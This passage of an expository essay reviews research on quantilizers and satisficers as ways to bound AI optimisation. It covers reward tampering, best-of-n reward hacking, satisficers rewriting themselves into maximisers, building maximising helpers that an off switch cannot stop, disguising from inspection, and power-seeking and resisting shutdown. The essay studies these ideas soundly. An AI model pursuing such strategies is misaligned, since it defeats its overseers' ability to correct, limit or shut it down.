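| Workers' policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Robot's policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The robot spends twice as much time at the furnace as the workers do, so the worst case is a hidden penalty there. When k is 1, this penalty can be as high as 10, which averages out to 1 for the workers and 2 for the robot. The robot's policy still has the better guarantee, but when k is 2, copying the workers is better.

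If the robot could divide its time among states freely, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. In practice, it may have to cross the workshop to reach the furnace, or wait in the storeroom for supplies. These constraints rule out many divisions of time, so in general no simple ranking of states describes the best policy. Kosoy proved that the agent can still choose each action based only on its current state, if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. But it may have to choose at random, which an ordinary maximiser in such a process never needs to do.

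She also gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

1. For any given set of penalties, the agent faces an ordinary decision process in which each state's reward is reduced by k times its penalty. (Here the penalties are scaled so that people's average is at most 1.)
2. The value of being in a state must be at least as high as what the agent could get from each action available there. This gives one inequality for every pair of state and action, and all of them are linear in the values and the penalties.
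3. The algorithm finds the penalties that leave the agent worst off. Since all the conditions are linear, this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.
4. To recover the policy, the algorithm goes through the pairs of state and action and tests how much probability it can require for each action without lowering the guaranteed value.

The algorithm partly answers the objection that quantilizing takes too much computation, because it doesn't have to draw and score a huge number of samples. But it needs a full list of states and their transition probabilities. Kosoy left for later work the case where an agent has to learn these.

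The penalties are also attached to single states, so the guarantee covers the harm of a sequence only if the state records the relevant part of that sequence. In the share-buying example, the state would have to include how many days in a row the agent has bought. Human traders reach five in a row on only one day in 100,000, so a policy of buying every day would make that state far more common and get a very poor guarantee. If the state left out this number, the algorithm would not account for the danger. Recording the entire history would cover every possible sequence, but even with only two options a day there are more than a million histories after 20 days. The algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but that number would grow exponentially with the number of days.

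### Learning from false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that do have to learn about their environment and sometimes receive false rewards. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Each state in the model has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in corrupt states.

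If any state might be corrupt, no agent can do well in every case. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the high one for the shower or the lower one for baking a cake. The paper therefore assumes that at most m of the N states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. It also assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half of the states then have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

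The quantilising agent in the paper explores until it has seen every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. It is therefore a threshold satisficer with aspiration level δ, except that it picks at random among the acceptable states instead of stopping at the first. It is also a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over states.

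At least (1 − δ)N states have a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case all m corrupt states also look acceptable and are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

A high δ makes the honest states more rewarding but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/N). The agent's regret, which is how far its reward per step falls short of what a fully informed agent would get, is then in the long run at most

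1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same assumptions, the regret can be close to 1 for an agent that maximises the observed reward or for one that tries to work out the true rewards by Bayesian reasoning.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and a hundred actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that usually maximises but sometimes acts at random will spend almost all its time in the corrupt state, because maximising leads there and so do nearly all the random actions. The quantilising agent picks between the two states rather than among the actions, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one.

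An agent that draws at random from all high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because most of those policies may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a general version for environments where the agent can't stay put. It chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is weak if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between rewards, and it has to evaluate every policy first, so they offer it for theoretical purposes only.

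The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The two comparison agents used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other, the softmax version, chose actions with higher estimated value more often. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

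| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets nothing. Picking at random should give an average of 0.72 with four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, and 0.6 with two goal tiles, and the results are close to these figures. With one goal tile, the average should be 0.45 for all three values of δ, because each admits the same two tiles. The agents scored less than this, and much less at the higher thresholds. The simple definition of the agent doesn't explain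 this shortfall.

The grid also does not meet the assumption that high rewards are common, since at most four of its 25 tiles are good. Quantilising helped anyway, because the good tiles usually outnumbered the corrupt one. In the boat race, an agent that circled to hit the same targets earned only about 20% more than it would have by winning. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantilising agent could give up about a fifth of its observed reward and choose at random among many ways of winning.

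### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In each game, he gave the agents a proxy that a maximiser could exploit.

| Game | Proxy | What the designer wants | Human episodes | What the proxy maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
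| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car episodes himself, shared the work on Hopper with a student volunteer, and took the pinball episodes from an existing dataset. He treated each episode as a single action, so in theory the multiplying factors of a day-by-day quantilizer don't arise. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the episodes by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of them. The imitator was a network trained on all the episodes. He reported results for q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the paper's description of its methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

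In all three games, the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the proxy maximiser did. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and pinball, selecting the top episodes made the quantilizers somewhat worse than the imitator, so most of the protection in those two games came from copying people.

Pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee, because the unmodelled part of its score can only be a penalty. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where the guarantee doesn't apply. This seems to be because people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to move well, so the top-ranked episodes were better than average by the designer's standard too. A quantilizer can do well without a guarantee if the proxy is a good guide to what the designer wants within the range of human behaviour, and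 a guarantee doesn't ensure that it beats imitation.

The trained networks only roughly matched the agent in the theorem. With q at 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 episodes of Hopper but only nine of Mountain Car and four of pinball, which is very little to learn from. In Hopper, the network averaged its predictions for each joint instead of drawing one at random. If people sometimes bend a joint forwards and sometimes backwards, the average is to keep it still, which they might never do. Taylor's limit doesn't cover actions outside the base distribution, so it doesn't strictly apply to such a network.

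### Best-of-n sampling

Many developers of language models use best-of-n sampling, a method closely related to quantilization. A program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* presents this as the simple way to turn a generative model into a quantilizer.

Taylor's limit also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it, so the probability of returning it is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the model's ordinary answers, however bad the reward model is.

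Best-of-10 differs slightly from a quantilizer with q at 0.1. It returns an answer from the top tenth only about 65% of the time, because sometimes none of the 10 draws is that good. Its answers are at the 91st percentile on average, while the quantilizer's are at the 95th. The two have the same limit on expected harm, but best-of-n scores somewhat lower on the proxy.

The factors multiply again when a language model acts in steps. If harm depends on the whole sequence, an agent that picks the best of four options at each of 20 steps has an expected harm of at most 4^20, or about a trillion, times that of ordinary behaviour. The limit is four times if the agent instead generates four complete runs and keeps the best.

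Repeated training has the same effect. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that a modest request, such as for a fairly good biologist, would gradually produce better results. Each round might change the model only slightly, but if every round trains it to imitate the top tenth of its previous outputs, the limit on expected harm rises tenfold each time. After five rounds, the limit is 100,000 times the original model's expected harm. Jermyn was not very reassured by this gradual approach, because he thought a continuous path could lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

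### When more sampling makes answers worse

A limit on expected harm doesn't show whether a larger n gives better answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions that best-of-n satisfies, the true quality of the answers can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls a rise followed by a fall reward hacking and describes it as inevitable, but the theorem also allows the other three patterns. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy and the true quality are related.

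In their first experiment, a small language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy score equalled the true score for most responses, but the experimenters reversed the relationship among the highest-scoring ones, so that a higher proxy score meant a worse response. As n increased, the true score rose at first and then fell.

Best-of-n sampling can turn a small flaw into a frequent error. If only the top-scoring 5% of responses are misleading, a single draw is misleading 5% of the time, best-of-10 40% of the time, and best-of-50 92% of the time. A quantilizer would return a misleading response 10% of the time with q at 0.5, and every time with q at 0.05.

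Khalaf and colleagues reduce this effect by "hedging". One form, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one at random, giving better-scoring responses a higher probability. When the flaw affected the top 5% of responses, well-tuned hedging achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 upwards. Soft best-of-n is also still limited by n, because it too can return only a response it has drawn.

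In a second experiment, closer to practice, the researchers trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they treated as the source of the true reward. Each small model learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these models led to hacking, and in those cases tuning the sampling method recovered the peak quality. Where a small model's reward conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

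The tuning requires either a sample of responses with known true scores or a better reward model to substitute for them, while Taylor's limit requires neither. The 10% gain comes from a problem in which the experimenters knew what the proxy had missed.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the same weakness, that a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers and tests this method on mathematics and reasoning problems. If the penalty is large wherever the reward model overrates an answer, best-of-n no longer favours those answers. This protection depends on recognising which answers are atypical, whereas the limit of n holds even if the program can't recognise them.

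### Penalties on average divergence

Developers also train language models directly against a reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

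The KL divergence can be small even when one ratio is enormous, because it depends on an average, while Kosoy's measure depends on the largest ratio. Suppose the original model gives a certain disastrous answer one time in a billion, and training raises this to one time in 100 without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The disaster is now 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats, even though it can't make any answer more than 10 times as likely.

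A KL penalty may still keep the ratios low in some cases. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. This limit depends on the range of the rewards, and there is no limit if the rewards can be arbitrarily high.

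According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the mismatch between proxy and true reward has a heavy tail. For example, suppose the reward model overrates one answer by a million points, and the original model gives that answer one time in a trillion. Making the answer a billion times as likely, or one in 1,000, adds 1,000 points to the average reward and about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty on that divergence would outweigh the gain only if it were more than about 50,000 points per nat.

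One way to remove these extremes is to score each answer by its percentile among the model's ordinary answers. The highest-rated answer then scores 1 and the lowest-rated 0, however much the reward model overrates some of them. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model would make no answer more than about 10 times as likely as it was before training.

Khalaf and colleagues also found a simple way to approximate this ideal by sampling. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with a random number of draws. For percentile scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. The one-line proof for best-of-n also applies, with the average number of draws in place of n. A developer can therefore cap every answer's probability with a KL divergence close to the minimum, though each answer takes several draws.

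KL penalties may still be useful in ordinary training, since *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns only what can happen with heavy tails. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, so a stronger penalty does appear to help. The paper derives the highest average reward that any method can achieve for a given KL divergence, and in its experiments best-of-n stays close to this maximum for every value of n. It also offers a theoretical explanation for why combining several reward models reduces hacking. These results compare methods by their average divergence, which a dangerous but extremely rare answer barely affects.

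## The objection that satisficers become or build maximisers

The limits on harm derived so far assume that an agent keeps choosing as its designers intended, but an agent that can rewrite its own program or write a new one may not. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raised this problem for threshold satisficers. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the threshold is 9, such an agent can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips.

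Armstrong's argument has three steps.

1. A maximiser of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Replacing the satisficer with a maximiser therefore never lowers expected U.
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its aspiration level, it can also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self.
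3. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, as it would be for an agent that already improves its own program, rewriting is the easier way to succeed.

He concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find an extremely good rule against this manoeuvre.

The first two steps show only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. The third adds a preference for easy solutions, which isn't part of the definition of a satisficer. *Other-izing*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the more cautious claim that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer will approve of a successor that satisfices, but it may also approve of one that maximises. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) goes further and denies that satisficers are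 reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would rather become maximisers than stay as they are.

### The game show

BruceyB, a reader of the 2011 post, described such a situation. Sally, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 9 paperclips, is a contestant on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows the rules and knows she will accept the 9 because they meet her aspiration level.

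| Contestant | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, aspiration level 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, Sally expects 8.5 paperclips if she stays as she is and 9 if she becomes a maximiser. Only the second reaches her aspiration level, so she rewrites herself as one.

The last row, which is not in BruceyB's example, shows that Sally could instead raise her aspiration level to 10 and remain a satisficer. The example therefore proves that she has a reason to change, but not that she has to become a maximiser. Armstrong's addition to his post partly answers this. An agent that can't work out in advance what every future situation will require may find becoming a maximiser a useful precaution, whereas an aspiration level of 10 suits only this game.

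The result also depends on the level. If it were 8.5 or lower, Sally would have no reason to change, and if it were above 9, even a maximiser couldn't reach it.

Another reader replied that a satisficer could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, so it would refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser. In this game it does, because only one strategy reaches 9. With a level of 8.5, accepting and refusing the first prize would both be acceptable, and the agent would still choose between them by its own rule.

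### Agents that have no reason to change

An agent that expects to reach its aspiration level as a satisficer gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. When a reader pointed this out, Armstrong answered that such an agent would be content to stay a satisficer and would never get anything done. He overlooked that the agent's expectation depends on the work it will do. If it stopped making paperclips, it would no longer expect to have 9 of them.

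But if a machine breaks down and the forecast drops to 7 paperclips, the agent is below its level again and has a reason to rewrite itself. Designers can't solve this by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the level. As a reply under the post noted, the agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its expectation can't fall if it receives no more information.

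The capped satisficer, which maximises the expected value of min(U, L), also has no reason to become an uncapped maximiser. Suppose the cap L is 9 and a gamble offers 10^101 paperclips with probability 10^−100. The gamble yields 10 paperclips on average, so an uncapped maximiser prefers it to a certain 9. The capped agent values the gamble at almost nothing, so an uncapped maximiser would be a poor replacement for it.

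However, as Armstrong replied, the capped agent is already a maximiser, so it will keep trying to make success more certain. In an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI system that needs only one pink car would turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if this made success slightly more likely.

A reader suggested to Armstrong that a satisficer with several goals might be safer, because maximising one of them could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that the agent could score itself by whichever goal is furthest below its target, and then become a maximiser of that score. The reader answered that a score covering hundreds of things people care about would be hard to raise while neglecting the rest. If so, many goals would make the resulting maximiser less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop the satisficer from becoming one.

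### Choosing among acceptable options

By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem was that the definition of a satisficer does not determine what it will do. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button in one minute's time to make a paperclip. It could wait and press the button, turn itself into a maximiser that would also press the button, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these meet the aspiration level. For a satisficer to do only the minimum required, as people imagine it will, designers have to define that minimum and build it in.

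Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why maximising is acceptable to a satisficer whenever at least one plan is. A satisficer in effect accepts or rejects each plan, and it never rejects a plan with higher expected utility than one it would accept.

This version of the objection doesn't predict that satisficers will become maximisers, since a satisficer that considers simple, familiar actions first might never reach the option of rewriting itself. But Arbital notes that an agent's reasoning contains many steps where taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one, so the agent could start maximising at some of those steps without ever deciding to rewrite itself.

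### Aiming for a range

A designer could rule out the maximiser's plan by setting an upper as well as a lower limit on the expected utility the agent aims for. Armstrong's two 2017 posts describe agents of this kind.

In one example, the range is 4 to 6 and three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one action, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always taking the better action yields 5, 10 or 10, an average of 8.3, which is too high. Always taking the worse one averages 1.7, which is too low. If the agent has to fix its choices in advance and can't toss a coin, only two policies fall within the range. One chooses 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0 over 10, for an average of 5, and the other reverses all three choices. Both policies rank the actions in a circle, which no utility function can do, so the agent is not maximising any utility function over them.

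An upper limit helps only if it is below what a maximiser could achieve. In another example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it chooses. Always choosing the higher number averages 2/3, so an agent whose narrow range is centred on 2/3 has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser. An agent that aims for 1/2 can choose at random. A third policy takes the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. Armstrong gives its average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48, because the higher of two numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6, not 1/3. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion, since no natural utility function corresponds to this policy either.

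The range also allows extreme plans if the agent deliberately makes them less effective. Suppose the stock-market agent aims for an expected utility between 8 and 10. The researched portfolio, at 9, is acceptable, but the agent could also rig the market with probability 8% and otherwise use the savings account, for an average of 9.84. It would then rig the market 80 times as often as human traders do. It could also rig the market every time and throw away nine-tenths of the profit.

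Armstrong did not offer the design for practical use, and a reply under one of the posts calls it highly unstable. The agent may avoid learning information that might move its expectation out of the range. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later project with a related approach. Its agents fulfil goals that designers specify as constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximising an objective.

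### Losing the original goal

A self-modifying satisficer may also become less capable of pursuing its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a perfect maximiser preserves its goals if it foresees the consequences of rewriting itself and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that this result does not hold for an agent that accepts any action within a small amount ε of the best. Such an agent is a threshold satisficer whose aspiration level is always ε below the maximum.

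The cause is discounting. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and, when it plans, counts each step as worth 0.9 times the one before. The most it can hope for is then 10 in total. If a successor will lose an amount δ from step t onwards, the agent at step 1 counts the loss as only 0.9^(t−1) × δ, and accepts it if this is no more than ε. The loss can therefore be as large as

ε / 0.9^(t−1), up to a maximum of 10.

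With ε at 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23 and everything by step 45. A successor that achieves nothing from step 45 onwards loses only 0.097 as valued at step 1, so the agent may accept it. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would apply the same tolerance again at each step and never fall more than 0.1 behind.

Maximisers with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function don't deteriorate in this way. Their errors lose some utility, but the limit on that loss doesn't grow with time. Maximisers therefore compare well on stability if their utility function is nearly right everywhere, which Goodhart's law gives designers reason to doubt. Tětek and colleagues also consider only the worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and there are no human operators to correct it.

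### When other agents penalise maximisers

Both Armstrong's argument and this result assume that nobody else reacts to the rewriting. Armstrong mentioned an exception in passing, when other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. Such penalties might be common in a shared environment. A stock exchange could close the accounts of trading programs it identifies as maximisers, and other firms might prefer to deal with a program that stops once it has enough.

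The penalty has to depend on what the agent is, not just on what it does. If the exchange only fines agents for rigging the market, a maximiser takes the fine into account and still does at least as well as a satisficer. But suppose the game show's producers inspect each contestant's program and send any maximiser they recognise home with nothing. If they recognise a maximiser with probability p, it wins 9(1 − p) paperclips on average, which is less than the satisficer's 8.5 when p is above about 5.6%. Even an inspection that usually fails could therefore remove the advantage of becoming a maximiser.

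A satisficer with an aspiration level of 10 would pass the inspection and play exactly as the maximiser does. The producers would have to look for any program that refuses the first prize, which is harder when there is more than one game. Penalties also give maximisers a reason to disguise themselves.

Another reader of the 2011 post suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because this would provoke opposition. It could instead make modest demands that people, or a more powerful AI system seeking to placate possible opponents, would grant. A maximiser can also make modest demands while it is weak, so the satisficer does better only if others can tell that its demands will stay modest.

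Competition can also strengthen Armstrong's argument. The trading satisficer with an aspiration level of 8 is satisfied with the researched portfolio because its expected utility is 9. If rival maximisers take the best opportunities and reduce the expected utility of every honest plan to 7 or less, rigging the market becomes the only plan left that meets the aspiration level. Designers could let the aspiration level fall, as Simon's car dealer cuts the price of an unsold car. The agent would then stay satisfied but achieve less.

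### Building a maximising helper

Preventing an agent from changing its own program does not remove the problem, because it may still be able to write a new program. A reader of the 2011 post thought this was the more serious danger. Building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way for a satisficer to reach its aspiration level. The satisficer stops once it has enough, but the helper may continue unsupervised.

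Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) extends the point to other safety measures. If designers limit an agent's computing time on a task, it can use a little of that time to build a helper without the limit. An off switch achieves little once the agent's helpers are at work, even if the agent is willing to let the designers use it. An agent that wants to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its helpers as well.

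Banning helpers would require defining them. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best attempt defined helpers as intelligences that plan and react to events, but the agent could then build one that avoids reacting in the way the definition describes. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong compares an imperfect definition to an excuse for building a helper that falls just outside it.

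Limiting an agent's total influence on the world might work better, since the limit would cover what its helpers do without designers having to identify them. Armstrong saw this as an improvement, but he worried that gaps in the definition of influence would leave dangerous helpers unconstrained.

### How often a quantilizer would build one

A quantilizer doesn't need a definition of a helper, because Taylor's cap on how often it takes any action also applies to building a maximiser. If people would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would build one at most one time in a thousand. Arbital describes this as the important idea in quantilizing, because a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximiser as readily as it would take any other adequate action, and a quantilizer wouldn't.

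This protection depends on how rarely the base distribution includes building an optimiser, and people do build them. A software engineer planning delivery routes may well write a program to search for the shortest one. A reader of *The subagent problem is really hard* observed that the whole field of AI is an attempt to create helpers. Arbital similarly describes an advanced human intelligence that at some stage "gets lazy and starts building an AGI", an artificial general intelligence, because that is easier than doing the work itself. A base distribution drawn from the behaviour of doctors might almost never include such a plan, but one drawn from AI researchers would.

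Suppose one engineer in 10,000 would respond to a hard task by building a powerful maximiser, and that such plans score higher than all others. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 would then build one 10% of the time. The high failure rate among people who try to build powerful AI systems is only slightly reassuring, because a quantilizer ranks plans by expected utility and so favours the attempts most likely to work.

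Taylor's limit concerns expected harm, and the harm of building a helper includes everything the helper goes on to do. A high base rate of building helpers is therefore not dangerous in itself. If people often write route planners and these do no damage, a quantilizer can write them too. Rare but extremely harmful helpers are a problem because a record of past behaviour may contain no example of a person building one, so designers could easily underestimate the harm in the base distribution.

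The risk also depends on how many decisions the agent makes. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of building a maximiser, the agent has a 63% chance of building at least one in 1,000 decisions. A single maximiser is enough to defeat the safeguard, because q does not limit the maximiser's own choices.

The base rate of building a dangerous maximiser may be higher in a learned model of people than among real people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a predictive model of a trusted policy. It argues from algorithmic information theory that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. It also reports an experiment in which further training of a language model gave evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, although current systems are too weak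 to show the exact failure it predicts. A quantilizer that draws on a similar model would have a related problem. If the predictor is unsure how people would act in an unfamiliar situation, it has to assign some probability to things they would never do, such as building a dangerous maximiser.

A quantilizer that uses a language model as its base distribution might not even have to build the maximiser. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model asked to write as a good and capable biologist. If the quantilizer draws many samples and keeps only the best, the selected text may come from the model imitating a deceptive AI system pretending to be such a biologist. A smaller q makes this more likely, because it favours answers better than any human biologist would give.

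## The objection that bounded agents still seek power

A satisficer that never rewrites itself or builds a helper might still resist shutdown, because even an agent that wants only ten paperclips has to keep running until it has made them. AI safety researchers count such resistance as a form of power-seeking. In the formal work, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve many different goals. It seeks power by keeping its options open, which usually includes staying switched on.

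Turner et al. (2021) proved that, in a class of simple environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open. Their proof covered only maximisers, so bounded agents might have been an exception. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to satisficers, quantilizers and many other agents.

### Counting goals in Pac-Man

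Their main example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, he meets a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only three outcomes, and the agent assigns a utility of 10 to one, 5 to another and 0 to the last. The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals that result from rearranging its utilities among the outcomes. Three different utilities can be arranged in six ways, so this orbit has six members.

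The table gives the probability that each agent survives. The satisficer has an aspiration level of 3 and picks at random among the outcomes that reach it. The quantilizer, which is not in the paper's example, has q = 0.5 and a base distribution that makes the three outcomes equally likely.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
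| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The maximiser dies under two goals and survives under four. Under either goal that leads to death, swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the maximiser survive to get the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it survive to get the apple. Each goal that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival, and all four counterparts are different.

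The quantilizer also favours survival under four goals and death under two. The satisficer's tendency is weaker, since it favours survival under two goals and is equally likely to live or die under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say in a caption that two-thirds of the goals make it strictly favour survival, but their own figures show only one-third. Their theorem still holds because it does not count ties.

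All three agents survive two-thirds of the time on average, and so would an agent that ignored its goal and picked an outcome at random. If an agent's choice depends only on the utilities, each outcome has the same chance of being chosen, averaged over every way of assigning those utilities to the outcomes. The agents tend to survive because two of the three outcomes require survival. Hard optimisation doesn't cause this tendency, so optimising less hard can't remove it.

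### The theorem and its assumptions

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here death, and B the larger set, here the cherry and the apple. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting its goal parameters can move its choice from A to B. Turner and Tadepalli's general version uses n different permutations. For every goal under which the agent favours A, they must meet three conditions:

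1. Each permutation produces a goal under which the agent favours B.
2. Each of these new goals is among those the agent could have.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new goal, even when they start from different goals.

The theorem is that, in every orbit, the goals that make the agent favour B then outnumber those that make it favour A by at least n to one. The proof uses the same counting argument as the Pac-Man example, where n is 2. An agent that chose death whatever its parameters would not be retargetable, so the theorem would not apply to it.

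A proposition in the paper's appendix covers satisficers and quantilizers. It has these assumptions:

- The agent chooses from a finite set of options, C. Each option leads to an outcome or to a lottery over outcomes.
- B contains n copies of A. This means that n relabellings, each of which only swaps pairs of outcomes, turn A into parts of B, and each relabelling leaves the parts made by the others unchanged.
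- Each relabelling turns C as a whole into itself.
- The satisficer picks uniformly at random from all the options whose expected utility reaches its aspiration level.
- The quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over C.

The third assumption is easy to break. Suppose Pac-Man can also choose a gamble with equal chances of death and the cherry. Swapping death and the apple turns this into a gamble between the apple and the cherry, which he can't choose. Only the swap of death and the cherry still qualifies, so the guaranteed ratio falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

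The fourth assumption excludes a satisficer that stops at the first acceptable option, as Simon's does. With an aspiration level of 3, such a satisficer dies under four of the six goals if it considers death first, and never dies if it considers death last. Designers could therefore reverse the tendency by making an agent consider shutting down before anything else, if they could ensure it kept to that order.

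Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for agents that minimise utility, for agents that draw several options uniformly at random and take the best, and for any other agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose an agent's reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most such rewards favour leaving. But the agent must be able to learn how to leave, and DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No change of reward can therefore retarget it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore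 tend to produce agents that seek power.

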